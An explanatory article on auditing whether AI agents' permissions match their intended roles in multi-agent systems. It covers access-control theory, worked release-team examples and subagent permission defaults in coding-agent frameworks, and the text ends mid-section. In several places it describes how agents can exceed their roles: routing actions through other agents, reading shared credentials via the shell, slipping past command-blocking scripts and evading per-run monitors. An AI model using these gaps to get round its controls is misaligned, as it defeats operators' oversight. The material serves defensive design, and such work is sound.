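# Checking that AI agents' permissions match their intended roles in multi-agent systems

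## Roles, assigned work and permissions

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, with its own instructions and its own context (the text the model works from at a given moment). A multi-agent system divides one job among several agents, so that one might write code and another review it. An agent's role is the part of the work that the system's designers intend it to do. Its permissions are the actions that the software running the agents lets it take on particular resources, such as writing to a certain folder. An agent's permissions should match its role. But roles are mostly recorded in written instructions, and permissions in settings and access keys. Different people may write them, and often nobody compares the two.

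Official guidance is still in draft. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026) is a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The project's web page gives deploying code to production as an example of what agents do, and NIST is still inviting comments there. The underlying ideas are much older and come from the shared computers of the 1970s and the office systems of the 1990s.

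### Agents, tools and credentials

*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find mentions of an event in recent emails, summarise what happened and save the summary to a text file. A language model by itself only produces text. To search the mailbox, the model outputs a request that names a tool and specifies its inputs. An ordinary program around the model runs the search and adds the results to the model's context, and the model then produces its next request. This repeats until the file is saved. A tool is any function that the surrounding program offers to the model, such as a web search or a command on a server.

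Many tools reach outside services, which require a credential, typically a password, key or token, to prove who is calling. An agent's permissions at the service depend almost entirely on that credential. If two agents present the same key, the service cannot tell them apart, and both have every permission that goes with the key. Security engineers call the entity to which a system grants authority a "principal", and *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines it as the unit of accountability. By that definition, two agents that share a key are a single principal, even if their instructions differ.

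An orchestrator is an agent that splits a job into parts and hands them to other agents, called subagents. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a working example in *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025). A user submits a question, and a lead agent plans the research and creates subagents, each with its own context and part of the search. The lead agent combines their results, and another agent adds the citations. In Anthropic's internal evaluation, this system beat a single agent by 90.2%, though multi-agent systems used about fifteen times as much text as an ordinary chat. Anthropic also lists separate tools and instructions for each subagent among the advantages, so dividing tools between agents is part of the design from the start.

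### Older ideas from computer security

Least privilege is the principle that a component should hold only the permissions its task needs. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles for shared computers and applied it to every program and user. Their main reason was that an accident or error can then damage only what the program can access. Their second reason, which matters more to an auditor, was that if few programs hold a privilege, few need examining when someone misuses it. Another of the eight principles, complete mediation, requires the system to check every access to every object. A reference monitor is software outside the agent that does this by comparing each action with a policy before the action takes effect.

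*Role-Based Access Controls* (Ferraiolo and Kuhn, 1992) proposed managing permissions by job. An administrator defines roles such as doctor or pharmacist, gives each role the transactions that the job involves, and assigns people to roles. A person can execute a transaction only while acting in a role that includes it and that the administrator has authorised them to hold. For example, a doctor can prescribe a drug, and a pharmacist can dispense it but not prescribe it. When someone changes jobs, the administrator changes that person's roles and leaves each role's permissions as they are.

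In that scheme, a "role" is a set of permissions, whereas an agent's role is the work it is meant to do, and nothing in the mechanism makes the permissions fit the work. Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) set out the standard formal versions of the scheme in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. They wrote that a security officer can configure roles to follow least privilege or to violate it, and that the model "cannot enforce" the principle. Access-control software only applies restrictions, and Ferraiolo and Kuhn had already pointed out that someone must first identify the user's job and work out the minimum privileges for it.

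A confused deputy is a component that uses its own permissions to serve a request from a party that lacks them. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells what he calls a nearly true story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare's compiler recorded usage statistics in a directory called SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write files there. The compiler would also write debugging output to any file a user named. One user named the company's billing file, which was also in SYSX. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler held the licence, and the billing information was lost.

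Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, its own licence and the user who had started it. The compiler could not indicate which of the two a given write relied on. The code had been correct until the staff added the licence. To discover that it no longer was, somebody would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

A narrower licence would have helped only in part. Suppose the staff had let the compiler write the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. The billing records would have been safe, but a user could still have named the statistics file and destroyed that, through a permission the compiler needed for its job. Hardy favoured capabilities, which are references that identify a file and authorise its use at once. A user who wants debugging output must then hand over a capability to a file that the user may write. (He was not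 a neutral party, since his employer by then, Key Logic, had built an operating system on capabilities.)

### Permitted, assigned and observed actions

People often conflate three sets of actions when they discuss what an agent "can do" or "is for". The permitted set, P, contains all actions the software lets the agent take. The assigned set, D, contains all actions that belong to the agent's role or current assignment. The observed set, U, contains all of the agent's recorded actions. An auditor finds P in tool lists, credentials and access rules, and U in logs. D is harder to find because it may be in a design document or in the agent's instructions, and sometimes it exists only as an understanding among the people who built the system.

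The mismatches follow from comparing the sets:

- An **excess permission** is an action in P but not in D, written P \ D.
- A **missing permission** is an action in D but not in P, written D \ P.
- A **scope violation** is an action the agent takes that is permitted but not assigned to it, written (U ∩ P) \ D.

Every scope violation therefore depends on an excess permission, but an agent may never use an excess permission, so it may never appear in U. Logs that show no scope violations are thus weak evidence that an agent has no excess permissions. If U contains an action outside P, either a check failed or the agent found a way around the checks, and the enforcement needs repair rather than the grants.

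The comparison also depends on how finely actions are described. Sandhu and colleagues pointed out that a permission can cover an entire subnetwork or one field of one record. In Ferraiolo and Kuhn's bank example, a teller who enters a deposit and an accounting supervisor who enters a correction need exactly the same read and write access to the same files. They differ in the procedure they run and in what goes into the transaction log. An auditor who wrote down permissions only as "read file" and "write file" would find the two employees' permissions identical and report no excess for either, even if the teller could also enter corrections.

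### A release team of four agents

In this invented example, four agents work on a software release. An orchestrator plans the work, a coder changes the program, a reviewer judges the change and a deployer puts the result into service. Six actions are possible: read the code, write to a branch (a separate version of the code for making changes), run the tests, approve a merge (accept the branch into the main code), deploy, and read secrets (the passwords and keys that the running service needs).

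| Agent | Assigned (D) | Permitted (P) | Matching | Excess | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | read code | all six actions | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| Coder | read code, write branch, run tests | read code, write branch, run tests, approve merge | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Reviewer | read code, run tests, approve merge | read code, approve merge | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Deployer | read code, deploy, read secrets | read code, deploy, read secrets | 3 | 0 | 0 |
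| **Total** | **10** | **15** | **9** | **6** | **1** |

The software grants 6 + 4 + 2 + 3 = 15 permissions, of which 1 + 3 + 2 + 3 = 9 match the roles. The other six are excess. Five belong to the orchestrator, and the sixth is the coder's permission to approve merges. The roles require 10 permissions, and the software fails to grant one of them, the reviewer's permission to run tests.

Simply counting excess permissions is misleading because it gives them all the same weight. The orchestrator's permission to run tests is probably harmless, but the coder's permission to approve merges defeats the purpose of having a reviewer. Auditors of human organisations call this a failure of separation of duties, the rule that no one person should be able to carry out every step of certain sensitive transactions. Ferraiolo and Kuhn use the standard example of initiating and authorising a payment. They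 also describe a looser version, in which one person may hold both roles but may not authorise a payment they initiated. A system applying this version has to check who is acting as well as in what role. The release team enforces neither version, and its orchestrator could write, approve and deploy a change without involving another agent.

Suppose a release goes as follows. The orchestrator reads the code and tells the coder what to change. The coder reads the code, writes a branch, runs the tests and approves the merge. The deployer reads the code, reads the secrets and deploys. Every access check passes, so the log contains no refusals, and the release record shows an approved merge. But the reviewer did nothing, although the designers had assumed that a second agent would examine every change before it went out.

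The checks worked as designed. Each one compared an action with P, and every action was in P. No check compared the actions with D, because the software has no record of D. Comparing the coder's log with the coder's role would reveal one scope violation in four actions, but someone looking only for failed checks would miss it.

The missing permission causes a different problem in a later release, when the reviewer does take part and requests a test run, which the software refuses. The reviewer can either approve the merge untested or ask the orchestrator, which has the permission, to run the tests. In the second case, the tests run and the release is probably better for it, but the orchestrator has done the reviewer's work, and the reviewer has brought about something outside its own permitted set. An analysis of permissions therefore has to consider an agent's effective reach, meaning everything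 it can bring about, including through other agents that act on its requests. If the coder had asked for a deployment in the same way and got it, the orchestrator would have been a confused deputy.

If the operators removed the six excess permissions and added the missing one, P would equal D for all four agents, and the coder could no longer approve its own merge. The reviewer could still approve a change without reading it, because no permission setting can make an agent take its assigned actions. Sandhu and colleagues left duties, meaning obligations to perform a task, out of all their models and said the subject needed further research. An auditor can still look for assigned actions that never appear in the log (D \ U).

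### Why agents are harder to check than fixed programs

For a conventional program, someone can in principle determine D by reading the code. Christodorescu and colleagues compare agents with Android apps. An app generally does a fixed set of things. Its developer picks permissions from a list, the user sees them on installation, and an analyst can inspect the code to find out why the app needs each one. An agent's sequence of actions can't be inspected this way, because the model makes it up as it goes. Christodorescu and colleagues also write that for agents there may be no developer intent beyond the user's request. That fits an assistant that operates someone's web browser, but it is too strong for a designed team like the one above. The team's builders described four roles, although their descriptions leave open which steps each agent will take.

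The permissions a system built on language models will need are easier to predict in some designs than in others. Anthropic distinguishes workflows, in which code written in advance determines the order of model calls and tool calls, from agents, in which the model directs its own process and use of tools. A designer can list the actions of each stage of a workflow beforehand, but can only predict those of an agent. Anthropic reports that even from identical starting points its research agents may take quite different valid paths, with one searching three sources and another ten, or reach the same answer with different tools. One successful run is therefore a poor guide to which permissions the next run will need, and an operator who wants to avoid denied requests has a reason to grant broad permissions.

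Assignments also change. In the research system, the lead agent defines each subagent's role while it works on the question, so part of D does not exist until the system is running. These definitions vary in quality. In early versions, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage", and one subagent looked into the 2021 automotive chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. These were search tasks, so the result was wasted effort. If agents that can approve and deploy were given such vague assignments, nobody could tell from the assignment whether a given action was a scope violation.

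When Ferraiolo and Kuhn proposed role-based access control, they expected a role's transactions to stay fairly constant while people came and went. Sandhu and colleagues cite a study of 28 organisations that found this pattern. They allowed that a "user" could be an autonomous agent such as a robot, but treated users as human beings for simplicity. A subagent's role may last for only one query, whereas a hospital job title lasts for decades, and no administrator reviews the subagent's role.

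Suppose the release team's coder is busy, so the orchestrator tells the reviewer to fix a small bug itself. This one-sentence instruction adds "write branch" to the reviewer's assigned set but leaves its permitted set unchanged, so the reviewer now has a second missing permission. If the operators grant it, the reviewer can write a change and approve it, and both actions fall within its assignment. Comparing P with D would then report no excess, even though the author and reviewer are no longer separate. An audit therefore has to check separately whether the orchestrator's role allows it to make that assignment.

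Even with one agent and one user, the right permissions can change from one request to the next. In an example from Christodorescu and colleagues, a user of GitLab, a service where programmers store code and track faults, asks an agent to comment on issue 745 that the work is done. Under least privilege, the agent could open that issue and write in its comment box, but do nothing else in GitLab or the user's browser session. When the user then asks for a summary of the same issue, the agent has to read the issue but no longer needs to write anything. The system could erase the agent's context and derive new permissions from the new request alone, which is safe but loses what the agent has learned. It could instead keep the context and adjust the permissions, but then text from the web page, possibly written by an attacker, is present while the system decides what to allow. Christodorescu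 and colleagues treat this as an open research problem.

Telling the coder never to approve its own merge, or training the model to comply, affects what the agent is likely to do, and so affects U, but it leaves the action in P. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that training a model never to do something gives only a statistical guarantee, which depends on the model's inputs and context. A check that refuses 99% of unauthorised requests still lets through 1%, which an attacker can exploit. Unless the software withholds the permission, the coder has to follow the instruction on every release.

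## What formal analysis can prove, and what it assumes

Comparing P with D for the release team took one small table. Since the 1970s, access control researchers have studied harder questions about such tables, including whether a permission can ever spread to a party that should not have it, and have proved which of these questions a computer can answer. Much of this work applies to agents, but all of it assumes that somebody has already written a policy.

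### Roles and separation of duties in formal terms

The role-based model consists of three sets and two relations. Let A be the agents, R the role names and X the actions that the software can permit. One relation, AR, pairs agents with role names. The other, RX, pairs role names with actions. Together they determine each agent's permitted set:

P(a) = { x in X : for some r in R, (a, r) is in AR and (r, x) is in RX }

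In the release team, AR pairs each agent with its role name, and RX pairs the name "coder" with the coder's four permitted actions. The definition doesn't include D, and the model would work just as well if "coder" were renamed "role 2".

Separation of duties adds a constraint to the model. The designers name two conflicting actions, here writing a branch and approving a merge, and require that no agent's permitted set contain both. P(coder) and P(orchestrator) each contain both actions, so both agents break the constraint. Once the operators make P equal D, no agent breaks it. A looser version only forbids an agent from approving its own change, and a table of permissions isn't enough to check that.

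A check on permitted sets also does not cover what agents can get from each other. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) repeats a warning from an earlier industry analysis that agents, unlike humans, can approve their own requests by routing them through one another.

### Effective reach

The analysis can include such requests by using a graph with an arrow from agent a to agent b whenever b acts on a's requests. The effective reach of a is P(a) together with the permitted set of every agent that a chain of arrows from a leads to. A program can compute this closure by starting from P(a), following the arrows, adding the permitted set of each agent it reaches, and stopping when it finds no new agents.

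Suppose the deployer acts on the coder's requests. The coder has four permissions and the deployer has three, and both can read code, so the coder can perform all 4 + 3 − 1 = 6 actions, either directly or through the deployer. If the operators remove the coder's excess permission to approve merges, it can still perform 3 + 3 − 1 = 5 actions, including deploying code and accessing the secrets.

| Agents that act on the coder's requests | Coder's own permissions | Coder's effective reach |
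|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| Deployer | 4 | 6 |
| Deployer, after the excess permission is gone | 3 | 5 |
| Deployer and reviewer, after the excess permission is gone | 3 | 6 |

In the last row, the reviewer approves whatever the coder sends it. Although P equals D for the coder and no agent holds both conflicting permissions, the coder can still get its own changes approved and deployed.

The closure treats every arrow as unconditional, which often overstates an agent's reach. If a reviewer reads each change and rejects the bad ones, the coder has much less power than if it could approve changes itself. For this reason, *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) uses separate graphs to record which agents can message one another and which can request a protected action. In its model, a message channel alone grants neither approval authority nor tool access. An auditor who drew an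 arrow for every message channel would find that nearly every agent can reach everything.

The closure can also understate an agent's reach, because agents influence each other through files as well as requests. Once deployed, the coder's program runs with the secrets that the service needs, so the coder could write code that copies them elsewhere without asking the deployer to read them.

*Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) lists what a sound model of delegation should guarantee, including that authority does not accumulate along a chain of agents. One way to prevent this accumulation is to let an agent serve a request only with permissions that the requester also holds. The deployer could then only read code for the coder. But the orchestrator's role includes only reading code, so after the repair the deployer would also have to refuse the orchestrator's request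 to deploy. The operators would have to give the deployment permission back to the orchestrator or record separately that it may request deployments it cannot perform. According to the paper, no widely deployed authorisation system fully solves delegation between autonomous agents.

Chen, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *AuthorityLens*, measured something close to effective reach in real products. They listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the workspace, and looked for the smallest groups of participants that could bring about each one in three coding agents. OpenCode has a Plan mode that stops its main agent from using the ordinary file editor, but the agent can still use the command line and delegate to agents that edit files. Plan mode therefore reaches the same 537 outcomes as the unrestricted Build mode, and a single participant can bring about each of them. Google's Gemini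 CLI removes the command line in its Plan mode, which reaches only 76 outcomes, compared with 552 in its other modes.

Chen and colleagues' results for OpenAI's Codex bear on separation of duties. Of 599 outcomes, 597 are reachable in the modes that ask for approval, and all are reachable in Full Access. But in the approval modes, 279 of the outcomes need a second participant, either the user or a reviewing model, whereas in Full Access the assistant can bring about every outcome alone. Chen and colleagues also distinguish between adding an agent whose participation is necessary, which separates duties, and adding one that can do the same things independently, which doesn't. Both make the system diagram look more divided. Their measure covers what the rules allow, so it counts a reviewer that approves everything the same as a careful one.

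### Whether a permission can spread

Effective reach is easy to compute while permissions and arrows stay fixed, but much harder if agents can grant permissions or create other agents. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied this problem with an access matrix, a table with a row for each subject (a user or running program), a column for each object and a list of rights in each cell. Commands change the table by checking that certain rights are present and then carrying out a fixed series of steps, which can enter or delete rights and create or destroy subjects or objects. In one of their examples, an early form of effective reach, a subject may read a file "indirectly" if it holds a special right over another subject that can read the file.

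A command leaks a right if it adds the right to a cell that did not contain it. The safety question is whether any sequence of commands, starting from a given table, can leak a given right. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer this for every system.

Their proof encodes a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, ownership puts the subjects in order, and rights stand for the symbols and the machine's current state. Each move of the machine becomes a command, and when the machine moves past the used part of the tape, a command creates a new subject. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Turing machine will reach its final state, so none can decide safety in general.

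The question does have an answer in restricted cases:

- If each command performs only one step, an algorithm exists. This rules out even a command that creates a file and makes its creator the owner, and Harrison and colleagues called such systems "not terribly realistic".
- If no command creates subjects or objects, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete. That puts it among the hardest problems solvable with memory that grows only polynomially with the input, and nobody knows a fast general method for them.
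- In the same year, Jones, Lipton and Snyder presented a specific system in which the time needed to decide safety grows only in proportion to the system's size, as O'Reilly's *Chapter 3. Foundational Results* recounts.

An orchestrator that starts subagents and gives them permissions is using create commands, so the general result covers designs of this kind, although a designer can still prove a particular one safe. With four agents, six actions and no new agents, the release team's table has 24 cells, each on or off. A computer can search all 2^24, or about 16.8 million, possible tables. Ten agents and fifty actions give 2^500 possible tables, which is too many to search, so the analyst needs a design with more structure.

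Safety is also harder to define than it looks. In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li found two errors in the 1976 paper. One was in the proof for single-step commands, which relied on the false assumption that deletions could never matter to a leak; they repaired the proof, and the result stood. They also pointed out that when a right is entered where it "did not exist before", "before" could mean before the last step or before the start. If an operator suspends the coder's write permission and later restores it, the restoration is a leak on the first reading but not on the second. *Safety Analysis in the NGAC Model* (2025), which studies the same question in a newer access-control model, also stresses how much the difficulty of the question depends on how it is formulated.

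Harrison and colleagues also recommended deleting "reliable" subjects from the table before asking whether a system is safe, since an owner who can grant a right to anyone makes every system trivially unsafe. In the release team, somebody would have to decide whether the orchestrator is reliable, and if it is, the analysis leaves out the agent with the most permissions. That decision is hard to treat as a formality, because Hardy's compiler did damage while doing only what its users asked.

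Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, reach a similar result about behaviour. They argue that no algorithm can predict whether an agent will run a program equivalent to a given dangerous one, because an agent combines a language model with a general computing device. With limits on context and running time, the question becomes decidable but PSPACE-complete. They also argue that agents proven safe separately can be unsafe together. The title's claim is broader than what applies to permissions, because an operator who stops an agent from running any programs doesn't need to predict which ones it would run.

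### Whether permitted agents can finish the job

Tight permissions can also make a job impossible to complete. In *Satisfiability and Resiliency in Workflow Systems*, Wang and Li (2007) studied the workflow satisfiability problem, which is to determine whether a set of users can complete a workflow under its constraints. In *On the Parameterized Complexity and Kernelization of the Workflow Satisfiability Problem*, Crampton, Gutin and Yeo (2012) define the problem using a set of steps, a set of users, a list of who may perform each step, and constraints such as requiring different users for two particular steps. A solution assigns every step to a user who may perform it, without breaking any constraint. They include software agents acting under a person's control among those who carry out steps.

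Three of the release steps are writing the branch, running the tests for the review, and approving the merge. If different agents must write and approve, and the approver must also have run the tests, the permissions as first granted allow only two assignments. Either the coder writes and the orchestrator tests and approves, or the orchestrator writes and the coder tests and approves. The reviewer appears in neither because it lacks permission to run tests. An algorithm would correctly report that the workflow is satisfiable, even though both assignments give the review to an agent whose role does not include it.

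After the repair, the only remaining solution is for the coder to write and the reviewer to test and approve. This is what the designers intended, but if the reviewer goes out of service, the job has no solution. Wang and Li call the ability to tolerate such absences resiliency. To get it, an operator must add a second reviewer or give another agent permissions beyond its usual role.

Wang and Li showed that the problem is NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case quickly. For example, if the only constraints are that certain pairs of steps need different users, finding a solution amounts to colouring a map so that no two neighbours match, with steps as countries and users as colours. For constraints requiring the same user or different users, Wang and Li found that the solving time grows very rapidly only with the number of steps, which tends to be small. *The Authorization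 Policy Existence Problem* (2016) notes that later work extended this result to other kinds of constraint.

Formal analysis can therefore easily handle a fixed team like the release team. Its assumptions fit other agent systems less well. Crampton and colleagues' definition excludes loops, but a reviewer may return a change to the coder several times. The definition also requires the steps to be known in advance, but an orchestrator such as Anthropic's research agent decides on them while it works. The system would have to solve the problem again whenever the orchestrator adds a step.

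### Plans, grants and policies

Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, survey recent work and state two conditions that allow for an agent choosing its own course of action. The first concerns the agent's plan. If G is the set of permissions available under the current grant, then the agent should choose a plan π that does the job well enough and satisfies

need(π) ⊆ G

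where need(π) is the set of permissions the plan requires. Their example is an assistant that has to write a report. It can process approved records locally, or retrieve a larger dataset and send it to an outside analysis service. Suppose both plans produce a good enough report. Every permission in the second plan may be indispensable to that plan, yet the task does not require them. A tool that computes the minimum permissions for a plan would still approve the larger set if the agent had already settled on the second plan. D therefore depends partly on which plans the designers regard as acceptable.

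The condition requires a plan to stay within the granted permissions, but those permissions may be wrong. When the coder plans to write, test and approve its own change, the plan passes because need(π) contains only actions in P(coder).

The second condition concerns what happens to a policy on its way into software. Let Q be the approved policy, M(Q) the credentials and rules that implement it, and E(M(Q)) all the effects that those controls allow. A mapping α translates these effects into the policy's own terms, such as the recipient and content of a message. The condition is

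α(E(M(Q))) ⊆ ⟦Q⟧

where ⟦Q⟧ is the set of effects that Q permits. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a user allows an assistant to send a particular summary to Alice, and Q records this correctly. The system then issues a credential that simply permits sending mail. The mail service checks the credential, finds it genuine and would deliver the summary to Bob just as readily. Sending to Bob is in E(M(Q)) and its translation is outside ⟦Q⟧, so the condition fails although each component did its own check properly.

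A computer can check this condition if the policy and the descriptions of each tool's effects are written in a simple enough formal language, the mapping includes every resource a call might touch, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. The descriptions are probably the weakest point, because a tool may start forwarding data to another service without any change to its name or inputs.

Some limits also depend on what has already happened. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with permission to buy one item, which delegates to two purchasing agents and lets each buy one. Both stay within their own limits, but the user ends up with two items. A single agent can also buy twice if it retries after a timeout when the first order had gone through. The remedy is a shared record that checks and reserves the remaining allowance in one indivisible step, along with an identifier that lets the shop recognise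 a repeated order. Ordinary software retries with the same identifier, but an agent may replan after a timeout, and if it splits the order or switches tools, the identifiers no longer match.

### Checks on single actions

The two purchases are a simple case of a more general problem. A guard that checks each tool call separately can approve every step of a run that breaks the overall policy. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) analyses this problem for a single agent, using a policy with five parts: the agent stays within the user's task (intent), discloses only what its purpose justifies, does not pass on data from forbidden sources (provenance), stays within the user's consent, and uses delegated authority only after rechecking it. A monitor that sees enough of one run can enforce four of these in their main forms. To enforce consent, for instance, it may need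 to keep a running total of what the agent has disclosed.

Checking the purpose part, by contrast, can require comparing runs. For example, an assistant arranging a meeting may disclose when the user is free, but the reasons for busy slots must not affect what it offers. In one run, a busy slot is an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the free times are the same, but the busy slot is a confidential interview and the assistant offers slot 11. Each offer is acceptable on its own, but the difference between them suggests that the hidden reason influenced the choice.

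The purpose rule requires that any two runs with the same task and the same authorised information disclose the same thing. Breaking the rule takes two runs that disclose different things, so a single run can never break it alone. Flagging any run on its own would therefore be a false alarm, and a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises false alarms cannot detect any violations, however good the model inside it is.

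The proof assumes that the monitor never raises false alarms. Without that assumption, a monitor could stop the leak by blocking every disclosure once the assistant has read private details, but this would also block most legitimate work. The proof also assumes that the policy leaves the agent some freedom in what it discloses. If the rules fully determined which slot to offer, the hidden reason could not influence the offer. When the agent's output is partly random, two runs may differ by chance, so even a monitor that compares runs gets only statistical evidence. Designers can avoid the problem by giving the step that produces the offer access to the free times but not the reasons.

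Pandey and colleagues tested the argument on nine language models acting as guards. When the models judged the calendar runs one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked 3, compared with 1 in a harmless control. When the same models were given both runs together, eight flagged all 30 pairs and Llama-4-Maverick flagged 17. The pairs were synthetic and differed only in the hidden reason, and ordinary use would rarely give an operator such pairs. An offline test of one agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, found no such leak in 80 episodes.

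Most role mismatches fall on the easier side of this division. A monitor that records who wrote a branch can stop the same agent from approving it, using only information from a single run. Pandey and colleagues tested a comparable case, cumulative consent. Without a guard, an agent built on Qwen3-30B disclosed too much in total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the stated purpose, it did so in 20 of 60. A guard that kept a running total brought this down to 0 of 60 and blocked none of the harmless runs.

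A reviewer that is supposed to judge code regardless of its author is harder to check. If it approves a change from the orchestrator but would have rejected the same change from the coder, its log contains only an ordinary approval. To detect this, an auditor would have to submit the same code under both names, probably many times. Pandey and colleagues model a single agent, but their proof does not depend on how many agents produced a run, so a joint log of the whole team should have the same limitation.

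### The map from role names to work

All of these methods take the policy as given. Zhou and Zhang treat writing a policy that captures what the user permits and enforcing that policy as separate obligations, and their second condition covers only enforcement. Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that specifying what a purpose authorises can take substantial human judgement, and that a wrong specification changes which disclosures count as violations.

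Suppose the operators have repaired the release team's permissions, but someone swaps two entries in AR, giving the coder the role name "reviewer" and the reviewer the role name "coder". The agents' instructions stay the same. The coder can now approve merges but not write a branch, and the reviewer can write a branch but not approve merges, so each has one excess permission and one missing permission. Yet no agent holds both conflicting permissions, so separation of duties is satisfied. The workflow also has a solution, in which the reviewer writes and the coder tests and approves. If the software enforces the policy exactly, Zhou and Zhang's second condition holds too, and if no command can change the table, no right can leak.

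These results would all be correct, because none involves the work that the names stand for. To find the swap, an auditor has to compare P with a description of D written independently of the policy. If the auditor takes D from the policy file because there is no other record of the roles, P and D will automatically agree and the auditor will miss the swap.

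## How mismatches get into designs and frameworks

Most of the mismatches that people find by reading agent software have ordinary causes, usually a default setting or a shortcut that made the system work, rather than a mistake such as swapping two role names. Each involves an assumption that nobody checked.

| How the mismatch arises | The unchecked assumption |
|---|---|
| A subagent inherits its parent's tools or credentials | Its role needs all of them |
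| Several agents share one service account | The service can still hold each agent to its own limits |
| The orchestrator holds every permission in the team | It will only plan |
| A role exists only as text in a prompt | The agent will keep to the text |
| Permissions belong to a role, but work arrives task by task | Every task needs exactly what the role has |
| An agent asks or creates another agent that has the permission | Refusing an agent an action stops it from bringing that action about |

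### What a subagent receives by default

The programmer Willison notes that coding agents now widely support subagents, so the default settings affect many systems. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* documents subagents in Claude Code, the company's coding agent. A user defines a subagent in a short file that gives its name, when to use it and its instructions, and can optionally list its tools. LangChain's *Subagents* covers Deep Agents, a library for building agents, and OpenAI's *Subagents* covers Codex. *Deep Agent*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a ready-made agent in Inspect, the institute's model-testing framework.

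| Framework | Setting | What a subagent gets if nobody specifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `tools` | "Inherits every tool available to subagents if omitted" |
| Deep Agents | `tools` | "Inherits from main agent by default" |
| Codex | `sandbox_mode`, `mcp_servers` and others | These "inherit from the parent session when you omit them" |
| Inspect | Tools of the built-in subagents | Research and planning subagents can read, list and search files; the general one "Inherits parent's tools" |

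In Codex, `sandbox_mode` restricts what an agent's commands can access, and `mcp_servers` lists connections to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. Claude Code withholds a few tools from every subagent regardless of role, such as the one for asking the user a question. According to an older version of the manual, subagents received "all tools from the main thread", so Anthropic has narrowed the default only slightly.

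Framework makers fit the tools to the role when they define the role themselves. Inspect's research subagent can only read files, and Claude Code denies its built-in Explore and Plan subagents write and edit tools. When a user defines a new role, the framework has no record of D and falls back on the parent's permissions.

Suppose the release team's designers specify no tools for the three subagents, and the orchestrator can take all six actions. All four agents then have all six permissions, for a total of 4 × 6 = 24. The roles need only 10, so the excess rises from 6 to 14. The reviewer also gains the permission it was missing. A designer who tests whether the agents can do their jobs will find that they can, and will have no reason to check for excess permissions.

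There are reasonable arguments for letting subagents inherit their parent's permissions. A subagent gets roughly what its parent already had, so creating one barely expands what the parent can do, and a subagent that lacks a tool it needs will fail at its task. But inheritance removes the separation between subagents, which matters only if the designers were relying on it, as the release team's designers were.

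An omission can also be accidental. Claude Code ignores any field name it doesn't recognise and reports no error, though a debug log lists up to five such fields. Someone who types `tool: Read` instead of `tools: Read` therefore creates a subagent with every available tool.

A correctly spelled restriction may still not block everything it appears to. One of Anthropic's example subagents, "no-writes", inherits every tool except Write and Edit. It keeps Bash, which runs shell commands, and these can write files. Chen and colleagues found the same gap in OpenCode's Plan mode. Another Anthropic example, a subagent that should only read a database, uses a script to inspect each shell command and block those containing words such as INSERT and DELETE. If the subagent's file is in a project folder the user has not yet marked as trusted, Claude Code skips the script but still runs the subagent.

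Deep Agents has a similar gap. Its subagents inherit tools, but by default they do not inherit the main agent's custom middleware, which is code that runs around model and tool calls. If a designer puts a spending check in that middleware, a subagent that inherits the payment tool can use it without the check. Subagents also inherit the parent's file permissions, but only if they have none of their own. Any rules written for a subagent replace the parent's entirely, so a designer who adds one rule must also repeat the parent's ban on the secrets folder, or the ban will not apply to that subagent. Subagents do inherit requirements for human approval.

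### Shared accounts and all-powerful orchestrators

Separate tool lists don't give agents separate credentials. In Claude Code, a subagent that refers to an MCP server by name uses the parent session's connection, so requests from a coder and a reviewer would reach the code-hosting service over the same connection. If all four release agents share an account there, its key has to permit all six actions that the team needs, even though no role needs more than three. An agent that gets the key, for instance by reading a configuration file through the shell, can call the service directly and bypass its tool list.

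A shared account also disables the service's own checks. If the coder and reviewer use one account, a service that forbids self-approval would reject every approval, because the author and approver would always be the same account. The operators would probably turn the rule off.

Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, built a small test system in which a main agent receives one broad credential and passes it unchanged to its subagents, an arrangement they regard as common practice. In 2,000 randomised simulations, a compromised subagent could always reach all 8,100 actions in the environment. When each credential covered only the delegated subtask, it could reach an average of 1.5. This difference follows largely from the design, since the shared credential already covered the whole environment. The test does show that subagents with a shared credential gain access to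 whatever operators connect to it, even if their jobs stay the same.

Inheritance also helps explain why orchestrators accumulate permissions. Tools pass from parent to child, so the easiest way to equip a deployment subagent is to give the deployment tool to the orchestrator first. Claude Code also lets a subagent's own file define the connection to a server, so that the main conversation never receives that server's tools. Anthropic recommends this partly to save context. But the Claude Code manual also illustrates delegation with a "coordinator" that may start two kinds of subagent, read files and run shell commands, even though its description mentions only coordinating.

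Some security designs have a similar effect. Dantuluri and Sundi require that authority can only narrow each time one agent hands it to another. The release team's orchestrator would then need the deployment permission back, unless the designers separately recorded that it may delegate deployments. A plain list of tools has no place for such a record.

### Roles that exist only in prompts

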